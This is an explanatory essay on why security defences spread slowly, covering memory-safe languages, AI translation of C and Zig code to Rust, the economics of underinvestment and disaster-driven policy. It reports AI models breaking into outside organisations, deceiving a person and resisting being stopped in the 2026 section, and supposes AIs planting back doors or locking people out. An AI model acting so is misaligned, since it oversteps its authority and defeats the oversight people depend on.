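Memory-safe languages prevent errors in how a program handles memory, so nobody has to find or patch those flaws later. New programs can use such a language from the start, but decades of code already in use are written in C and C++, which don't offer this protection.

### Reading past the end of a buffer

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for a piece of data. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL let attackers read past the end of one. A computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but the server didn't check the stated length against the real one. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte and roughly the next 64,000 bytes in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

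C allows this because a C program has no automatic record of where a buffer ends. In Rust, the best-known newer alternative to C, a buffer normally comes with its length, and the program checks requests against it. A request for byte 5,000 of a one-byte message stops the program with an error, so the server may crash but doesn't leak any data. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, also rejects code that could use memory the program has already released, another common error that attackers exploit.

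Some code has to step outside these rules, for example to control hardware or call a library written in C. Programmers mark it as "unsafe" and take responsibility for what the compiler can't check. Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in software written in Java, which is memory-safe.

### The existing code

C dates from the 1970s and, according to DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, runs everything from smartphones to space vehicles. The FBI and CISA found in 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe code to memory errors. Windows alone contains some 50 million lines of C++, according to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*.

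Companies and public bodies rarely rewrite code on this scale. Dan Wallach, who managed DARPA's work on the problem, told Hurley (2024) that organisations can't afford to pay enough people to do it by hand. A rewrite also means pausing other work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating its 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no new features or security fixes in the meantime. Users would then have had much the same program, with some new bugs.

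### Android's new code

Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024), although most of the code was still in memory-unsafe languages. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, puts the 2025 share below 20%. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

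Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and caught it before release. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. The comparison is biased towards Rust because people have spent longer searching the older code. But even if Google has missed nine Rust flaws for each one it found, C and C++ would still have about 500 times as many per line.

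Rust also made Google's developers faster. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Few defences benefit their adopters so directly. Griliches' account of hybrid corn, in which more profitable technologies spread faster, implies that Rust should spread quickly.

Even so, new Rust code didn't overtake new C++ in Google's own part of Android until 2025, about six years after the shift began. Device makers are further behind. *Memory Safe Languages Offer Protection for Devices and TCO* (2026), published by AdaCore, which sells tools for safe languages, reports that 6.8% of current projects use Rust and that this should reach 14% in three years. On the logistic curve, that growth gives a *k* of about 0.27, so Rust would need almost ten years from now to reach half of projects.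 Some of the remaining projects will use other safe languages, such as Ada.

### How flaws in old code decline

Google could leave the old code alone because its flaws become rarer with age. People find and fix some every year, and code that nobody changes gains no new ones. If the average flaw lasts *m* years, the share still present after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*m*),

and the half-life is *m* · ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. Google's simulation of a codebase like Android's uses an average of 2.5 years. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software whose lifetimes imply that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. That corresponds to an average of about 4.1 years.

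The table shows how many of today's flaws would remain if nobody wrote another line of unsafe code.

| | Average lifetime 2.5 years | Average lifetime 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Left after 13 months | 65% | 77% |
| Left after 5 years | 14% | 29% |
| 90% gone | 5.8 years | 9.4 years |

During the 13-month takeoff in the growth-law example, between a quarter and a third of the flaws would disappear. The real decline would be slower, because no large organisation can switch all its new code at once. In Google's simulation, the switch takes ten years. Safe languages therefore mainly help organisations that adopt them years before takeoff begins.

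Recent discoveries raise doubts about the decay model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

A few old flaws are consistent with the model. With the longer average lifetime, about 2% of flaws would survive 16 years and about one in 700 would survive 27, and there is a lot of old code. The larger problem is that researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody eventually found, so the average leaves out flaws that no earlier tool could detect.

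Suppose 80% of flaws decay with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, and the other 20% are invisible to existing tools and don't decay at all. Studies would find an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which implies that under 2% of flaws remain after ten years, when the true figure would be about 21%. An AI system that could detect the hidden flaws would then find many more in old code than the Android results suggest. Defenders with a similar AI could find them too, but their reports would join the queue of flaws that maintainers haven't yet fixed.

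The size of the hidden share is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would need the ages of all the flaws that AI tools find, not just the most striking ones, and the amount of code of each age that the tools searched. If the hidden share is large, leaving old code alone is a mistake, at least where it handles data from the internet.

### Deadlines without penalties

Governments have recommended memory-safe languages for several years. In December 2023, CISA (2023) and partner agencies from five countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), asked software makers to publish roadmaps for adopting them. The White House's cyber office endorsed the languages two months later but, according to the non-profit ISRG (2024), accepted that not everything needs rewriting.

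CISA and the FBI then set a date in *Product Security Bad Practices*, which treats it as dangerous for a maker of memory-unsafe products to have no memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. Under the guidance, the roadmap should give priority to code that faces a network or handles encryption. Products whose support ends before 2030 are exempt. About six months before the deadline, CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) announced another guide from CISA and the NSA.

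The deadline for publishing memory-safety roadmaps passed without penalties. CISA (2025) calls the guidance voluntary, although wrocpp (2026), a blog about C++, describes companies without a roadmap as out of compliance. According to notes by a programmer who writes as tamnd, nobody keeps a central count of which companies published one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that the two officials who led CISA's Secure by Design campaign, which promoted the roadmaps, had left by November 2026 and started their own organisation.

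Full compliance would only have produced plans. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a set of slides from April 2026, Rebert (2026), who works on memory safety at Google, suggests that the transition itself might take until 2060, or until 2035 if software work becomes 10 to 100 times faster. He puts a question mark next to each date.

Rebert also lists a cheaper measure than rewriting, which is to leave the code in C++ and have the compiler add bounds checks to buffers. These checks would stop a flaw like Heartbleed, but they don't stop a program from using memory it has already released, which Rebert calls the remaining gap. Fil-C, a compiler that makes C code memory-safe, prevents that too, but the resulting programs can need up to four times as much processor time.

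### Translation by AI

In July 2024, DARPA announced its TRACTOR programme, which aims to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. A year later, four universities received a $5 million award to work on it (Barrett-Wilt 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). No tool yet translates all C into safe Rust by fixed rules, as Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* explained in August 2026. Intel's tool translates with a language model, then tests whether the old and new programs behave the same.

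Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six medium-sized interpreters (programs that run other programs) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. A person had to intervene one to 11 times per program, and every translation passed all the tests supplied with the original.

In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote that he wanted to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. His target, quoted in van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Microsoft later described the work as long-term research. Bitfield Consulting thought that AI would probably never do such a job on its own.

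Five months after Hunt's post, Sumner exceeded Hunt's target rate by translating all of Bun into Rust in 11 days, or about 1.5 million lines a month. Bun was written in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He wrote rules for the translation with the model, tried them on three files, and then ran up to 64 copies at once. Two other copies reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

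Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both have an interest in the result. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison confirmed in July that Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on a very large number of computers, included it.

Success on this scale makes the proposal in *The Great Refactor* look more practical. Bradley and Sastry suggest a dedicated organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. At Bun's cost per line, the computing would come to about $31 million. The project is seeking $100 million, according to daily.dev. Ten teams working at Bun's pace would finish in about seven months.

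That estimate covers only the first draft, and it assumes that every library is as easy to test as Bun. Sumner had more than a million automated checks, written in a different language from Bun itself. Many open-source libraries have far fewer, and their maintainers might not know Rust. Even Bun took longer to make ready for general use than to translate. On 19 July, 66 days after Sumner merged the new code, Willison found that Bun had released it only as a test version.

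### What passing the tests leaves open

Two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently. After the new version had passed every test, Sumner's team found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one case, the old code did a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes such checks from finished products, so the step still ran in the versions that developers test but no longer ran for users. The team has fixed all 19 faults, but a similar one in a power station's controls could do damage before anyone noticed it.

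The Rust version of Bun also has about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines in unsafe blocks, and it still depends on large C and C++ libraries. One of the translation errors that the reviewers caught compiled but would have released memory that a C library was still using. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Vander Stoep reports that this code has been less prone to flaws than C or C++. But Google's programmers wrote those blocks deliberately and reviewed them with extra care, so the same may not be true of blocks that an AI translated from another language.

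A misaligned AI could hide a back door in a translation, just as it could in a patch. No person can read a million new lines closely, and in Bun's case the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote them. Rust helps somewhat, because its compiler applies the same rules whoever wrote the code, and human reviewers can concentrate on the unsafe blocks. The compiler would not detect a back door in the program's logic, such as a login check that accepts a secret password.

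Certification adds a lag that faster translation doesn't shorten. Aviation authorities review evidence of how flight software was developed and tested before approving it, and its makers would have to produce much of that evidence again for a translated version. Makers of medical devices and railway signals face similar requirements. AI could help prepare the documents, but the authority would still have to review them and might want to see the new system in operation before approving it.

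Translation doesn't help devices that no longer receive updates, which will run their old C code until somebody replaces them. Phones that no longer get new versions of Android don't benefit from Google's safer code either. CISA exempts products whose support ends before 2030, including many of these devices, and some of them will still be in use long after that date.

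## Security as a public good, and why too little of it is bought

Google benefits directly from writing safer code in Rust, but many defences mainly help people who didn't pay for them. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order loses a sale and protects strangers who will never hear of it. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone other than the decision-maker. A benefit is a public good if it reaches everyone, including people who paid nothing, and one person's use leaves no less for others.

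Buyers who weigh the price against only their own share of the benefit buy too little security, or buy it late. According to the US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), externalities may lead even rational companies to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society. Under Griliches' account of adoption, a defence that mostly benefits others should also spread slowly, even when it is cheap and ready to use.

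### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall depends on how individual efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with a walled city. If the whole wall has to be strong, the builders' total effort decides whether the city survives. If the wall varies in height, attackers climb over the lowest stretch. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

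The security of a shared program depends on the total effort spent searching it for flaws, since every hour anyone spends makes it a little safer. An office network's security depends largely on its least protected computer, because a hacker who gets into that one can often reach the rest. In vaccine development, the best single effort matters most, because once one laboratory has a vaccine that works, a worse one adds little.

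Suppose ten companies use the same encryption library and each would lose $1 million in a breach. A breach is certain if nobody checks the code, and every $100,000 spent on checking halves the chance. A company that counts only its own losses stops spending at about $280,000, when the chance is 14%, because another dollar would save it less than a dollar. The other nine then spend nothing, since the library is already as safe as any of them would pay to make it. If the companies counted the losses of all ten, they would together spend about $610,000 and bring the chance down to 1.4%. The extra $330,000 would save them about $1.3 million in expected losses.

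Adding users doesn't fix underinvestment in security. Varian shows that when users are identical, adding more leaves their total effort unchanged, while the ideal amount rises. When users differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort. Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations, although a large share of the world's web servers depended on its code.

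In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, so the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. Larger groups are more likely to include someone with very high costs, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. Spending money on the most reluctant participants would therefore do more good than rewarding careful ones. For DNA screening, that would mean helping the suppliers who don't yet screen.

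Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to win or lose. If defence costs less than attack, relative to what each side has at stake, the attacker gives up. If attack costs less, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces constant pressure.

A defender that ignores harm to others can buy too little defence to make an attacker give up. Suppose a unit of defence costs a power company 1/20 of its stake, while a unit of attack costs the attacker 1/50 of its own, so the attacker keeps going. If a blackout would cost the whole region ten times what it costs the company, a unit of defence costs only 1/200 of the region's stake, and it would be worth the region's while to pay for enough defence to make the attacker give up. AI that made attacks cheaper would put more defenders in the power company's position, unless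 it cut the cost of defence as much.

### The neighbour's unchecked bag

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta, which went through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem, in which an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but not those that arrive from other airlines.

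Suppose two airlines can each buy a screening system for 90, and a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 20% chance of passing one on to the other airline. The table shows one airline's expected cost.

| | Neighbour screens | Neighbour doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 90 | 290 |
| Airline doesn't screen | 100 | 280 |

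If the neighbour screens, screening costs 90 and removes an expected loss of 100, so it pays. If the neighbour doesn't, there is a 20% chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane anyway. Screening then helps only in the other 80% of cases, so it is worth 80 and doesn't pay.

The model therefore has two stable outcomes. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 90 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. Both are better off if both screen, but neither gains by starting alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. The airlines would face one if screening cost 110. Neither would then buy it even if the other did, although both would still be better off if both screened.

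When screening costs 90, a subsidy of slightly more than 10 would persuade one airline to screen. Its neighbour would then gain by screening too, and once both did, the first would no longer need the subsidy. Together the two airlines would save 380. A later paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), found that the cheapest way to tip a whole system is to move the smallest group whose change of course brings everyone else along. A temporary subsidy fails with airlines whose costs exceed 100, because they would stop screening when it ended. They would need a permanent payment or a rule.

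Computer networks make the problem worse, because a bomb explodes only once while a virus can infect every machine it reaches. Even if none of a very large number of airlines screened, screening would still be worth about 82 to each. But if every unprotected computer on a network has a 10% chance of infecting yours, protection worth 100 in isolation is worth about 35 with ten such computers and about 0.5 with fifty. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the incentive to protect a machine falls to zero as the number of unprotected machines grows without limit.

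Real companies do protect their computers even when the computers around them are insecure. The model assumes that a second breach does no further harm, but a company can suffer several breaches and gains something from preventing each one. The direction of the effect still matters for adoption lags, because each newly protected machine raises the value of protecting the rest, so a campaign that struggles at first may speed up later. With vaccination, by contrast, each person vaccinated reduces what the remaining people gain from it, so uptake can stall near the end.

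### What a company would spend for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad classes of formula with this property, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it did nothing more, and it is often much less.

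In one example, a company expects to lose $400,000. Its best choice is to spend $100,000 on security, or 25% of the expected loss, which cuts that loss in half. Spending another $10,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $9,500.

The calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the company. Suppose customers also face an expected loss of $1.2 million, bringing the total to $1.6 million. The same formula then gives a best amount of $300,000, which would cut the total expected loss to a quarter. That spending is 75% of the company's own expected loss, about twice the 37% limit. A manager who follows the rule correctly would still leave customers with much more risk than they would accept if they could pay to reduce it.

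Gordon and Loeb say they did not design their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They also assume that a company already has basic security and that new measures have no fixed costs, and they leave open whether the limit holds for other formulas. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much a country should spend on preventing a pandemic or a takeover.

Customers can't easily correct the shortfall by choosing safer companies, because they can't see how much a company spends on security. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* models this problem. In the model, companies try to signal their spending to attract clients but still invest too little.

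### Hidden and visible car trackers

LoJack, the car tracker that IFP cites in favour of partial DNA screening, became available to American drivers in 1986. When an owner reports a theft, the police remotely switch on a hidden transmitter and follow its signal. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have the device, so its owner's car is no less likely to be stolen than others nearby, and any fall in thefts benefits everyone who parks in the area.

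Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated that every three LoJack devices in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. Theft rates fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after LoJack arrived, but other things were also changing car crime at the time. The estimate per device is better evidence because it comes from comparing cities with and without LoJack.

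The lecture slides *Lojack* use a chop shop, a workshop that breaks up stolen cars for parts, to show how so few devices can matter. If the shop takes in 50 cars a year and 3% of cars have the device, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 50 has it, and that one car can lead the police to the shop. In Los Angeles, LoJack helped the police close 53 chop shops.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an extra anti-theft device brought society about fifteen times what it cost. Owners and their insurers together received less than 10% of the benefit, so they could expect at most about one and a half times the cost. For an insured owner, most of that went to the insurer. Insurers' discounts were much too small to get enough people to buy, so many drivers had little reason to get the device.

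In Mexico, LoJack had a different effect because thieves knew which cars had it. Ford installed the device free in some new models in four states and advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the programme, so nearly a fifth of the avoided thefts had only moved elsewhere. Visible protection can therefore harm people who lack it, and buyers may purchase too much of it because they don't take that harm into account.

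The displacement in Mexico was limited, apparently because thieves wanted parts for particular models. An AI system looking for computers to run on would probably be less selective. Visible protection at one company might then push it towards another, in which case society would benefit less than the company that paid. If every company took the same measures, the system would have fewer places to go.

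### When one company bears most of the harm

A large company can have good reasons to pay for security that smaller ones would neglect. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar point about insurance, using an example of two airlines that would each pay 90 for screening. An insurer that covers only one of them would give it a discount of at most 80 for screening if the other doesn't screen. An insurer that covers both could require both to screen and give each a discount of 100, which is more than the screening costs.

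Companies that run browsers, phone systems and cloud services are in a similar position to the second insurer. When criminals attack Android phones, Google pays for some of the repairs and risks losing customers, so it benefits from safer code on all of them. It could also introduce Rust without waiting for millions of phone owners to agree. Underinvestment in security is therefore likely to be less severe where a few platforms control the software than in old industrial equipment or small open-source projects.

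This argument is weaker for catastrophic harm, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion made a mistake that did $5 trillion of damage, it would bear at most 1% of the harm. Many defences also have no equivalent of a platform. Hundreds of companies sell synthetic DNA, and none of them would bear more than a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic.

### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

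Some AI companies now pay for defences against the abilities that they and their competitors create. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. OpenAI had promised defenders $10 million in credits two months earlier. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and they pay for work by AI models, but the slowest parts of Glasswing have been human review and repair, and organisations need cash to pay people for that work.

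The largest promise came from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to protect society from the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money or by when it would spend it, so the amount for defence is unknown.

The US government has paid for some new defensive tools while trying to cut larger programmes. In August 2025 DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in a competition to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so defenders could use them for free. That year the White House also proposed cutting CISA's budget by $491 million, more than fifty times the total of those prizes. In August the health department said it would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines,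 worth almost $500 million. Vaccine makers can adapt mRNA designs to a new virus quickly, which could shorten the response to a pandemic.

Competitions and model credits suit problems that one good tool can solve for everybody. Shared code also needs steady work from many people, which is harder to get anyone to pay for. A thousand companies could fund the $100 million Great Refactor by paying $100,000 each, but any one of them could pay nothing and get the same safer code if the other 999 paid.

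## Focusing events: why protection tends to follow disasters

Governments can overcome free-riding by taxing everyone to pay for a defence or by requiring everyone to install it. They often do so only after a disaster, even when engineers had proposed the defence years earlier.

### How a disaster opens a window

In political science, a focusing event is a disaster that changes what governments pay attention to. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term precisely enough to test. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group of people, or shows that worse harm is possible, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change anything.

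The idea came from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He also counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events, which Birkland (2018) considers too broad. In Kingdon's account, change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready and the political mood favours action. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. A disaster can quickly make the problem obvious and shift the mood, but a good proposal can rarely be developed in time, so advocates have to draft proposals beforehand.

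These windows also close as public attention fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that begins with alarm and confidence that society can fix the problem. People then realise how much the solution costs and who would have to give something up, so interest declines and another issue takes over. Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlast it. Public attention therefore needs to last until a government has passed and funded a law, but it need not last until every owner has installed the protection.

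### What voters reward

Elections give officials little reason to act between disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county votes from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They tested whether the president's party did better where it had spent more, after allowing for each county's usual vote, the national swing and the damage itself.

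Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it served whole communities, as clearing debris does. Voters therefore seem to undervalue public goods even after a disaster has shown the need for them.

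Healy and Malhotra estimate that an average dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. They put the saving over all later years at about $15, after allowing for interest and wear. Their standard error gives a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure, so preparedness probably paid for itself, but the size of the return is uncertain. They note that the next dollar would save less than the average one if governments fund the most urgent projects first. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness each year.

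According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, research from 2022 found that voters were more interested in funding preparedness than legislators tend to assume. The two findings are compatible, because a person can favour flood defences when asked about them and still not think of them on election day.

### Lifeboats and cockpit doors

About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912. Its lifeboats had room for only about half the people on board, but it carried more boats than the law required. Britain's requirement, set in 1894, increased with a ship's size only up to 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size. Alexander Carlisle, who had helped design the ship, told the British inquiry that he had drawn up plans for many more boats before the sinking.

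Shipping lines began adding lifeboats within weeks of the *Titanic*'s sinking. Its sister ship, the *Olympic*, began a six-month refit that autumn, which gave it lifeboat places for everyone and a stronger hull. In July 1912 the US Congress required larger passenger ships to keep a radio watch day and night, because the radio operator on a ship near the *Titanic* had gone to bed before the distress calls. On 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking, a conference in London adopted the first international Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone, constant radio watches and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from taking full effect, and its replacement came into force only in 1933.

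Quick fixes can also do harm. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes steamer, rolled over at its dock in Chicago and more than 800 people died. The ship was already unstable, and its owners had added lifeboats to the upper decks weeks earlier.

Before September 2001, airliners had light cockpit doors, partly so that crews could escape through them and air could pass if either side suddenly lost pressure. But the Israeli airline El Al already used stronger doors. Airlines had also had warnings. In 1999 a hijacker killed the captain of a Japanese airliner in the cockpit, and in December 2000 a passenger burst into the cockpit of a British Airways flight to Nairobi and sent it into a dive.

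After the attacks, Congress passed an aviation security law in 69 days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines fit temporary bars without the usual approvals. In January 2002 it issued a standard for permanent doors with a deadline of 9 April 2003, which gave airlines about 15 months to protect their whole fleets. Congress helped to pay.

A second barrier, which protects the cockpit when a pilot steps out, came after the policy window had closed. Congress ordered it for newly built airliners in 2018, and the FAA did not finish the rule until 2023. The stronger doors also created a new danger. In March 2015 a co-pilot on a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. A misaligned AI that already ran part of a system could likewise use that system's defences to keep people out.

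In both cases the disaster created the political will to use a remedy that engineers already understood. A disaster would do much less if no remedy existed. An AI disaster might persuade legislators to require reliable control of very capable systems, but researchers would still have to work out how to achieve it.

### Disasters that changed little, and action without one

In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people, 20 of them children, at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The problem was obvious and a popular proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers was ready, but four months later the proposal fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Texas's power stations also remained largely unprotected after the 2011 freeze.

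Other protections came before the harm. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, four years after chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer and seven years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Programmers repaired the Y2K date error before it could do much damage. Such successes are easy to forget because no disaster followed.

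Famous cases therefore make disasters look more certain to produce protection than they are, and make early action look rarer than it is. A fairer test would include ordinary disasters. Healy and Malhotra's data come close, because 95% of their county records include some damage in the three years before an election. Relief spending rose with damage, but preparedness spending did not rise detectably. This suggests that most disasters bring money for repairs and little new protection. But the method compares counties, so it would miss a national reform that followed one very large disaster.

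### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) lists further disclosures over the next three months. Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that their models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics. One Anthropic model had sent a false tip to a police website. Another had tried to trick a person into approving malicious software, and was hard to stop even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. According to the timeline, industry critics blame many of these events on the companies' own security lapses.

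The public learned of several incidents long after they happened. The Australian breach became public after 98 days, and Google's after about four months and an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. People notice an earthquake immediately, but a company can largely decide when public attention to incidents like these begins.

As Kingdon's account would predict, much of the political response drew on existing proposals. On 2 June President Trump had ordered a scheme for testing new models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A draft federal law that two House members had released in June became the FRONTIER Act, according to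 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a law on advanced AI on 6 July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In 2024 California's legislature had passed a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then returned to parts of it after the breach, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

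The table lists the main steps after the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on AI companies? | Planned or proposed earlier? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to slow or shut down | No, still in committee in late November | California's 2024 bill had a shutdown requirement | Broadband Breakfast |
| 9 September | California laws on registering and setting standards for AI auditors | No, companies don't have to use the auditors | Yes, the bills dated from 2025 | CalMatters |
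| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to draft safety proposals | No | Partly, from the 2024 bill | CalMatters |
| 26–28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models and delays GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | Ortutay |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on controls and audits | No | The June order was also voluntary | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 October | Trump announces a federal task force, which has 120 days to report | No | No | Crowell & Moring |
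| 10 November | House bill to require government reviews before release | No, in committee | It would make the June scheme compulsory | MeriTalk |

None of these steps put a new legal duty on an AI company. Existing law only partly covered the incidents. California already required companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation that can compel testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agency is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

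The companies voluntarily agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for board committees to review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even if every company meets the first deadline, the auditors will arrive more than five months after the disclosure.

A hurried proposal can fail to cover the event that prompted it. The House shutdown bill, for example, would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill applies only to incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others, but the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

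Public attention has lasted so far. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though some of them may have been thinking of electricity bills. On 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Congress acted in half that time after the attacks of September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. The AI incidents of 2026 frightened many people, but nobody is known to have died in them.

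California has moved further towards binding rules. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that include mandatory audits, reports of critical incidents within 48 hours and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators had drafted bills by early December, but Newsom's successor will probably decide whether to call a special session to pass them quickly, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

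### Whether a warning would come early enough

In a fast takeoff, the first event big enough to produce binding rules might come too late for those rules to help. The cockpit doors took 19 months to spread. At that speed, adoption of a protective measure would be complete by the end of the 13-month takeoff in the growth-law example only if the focusing event came at least six months before the takeoff began.

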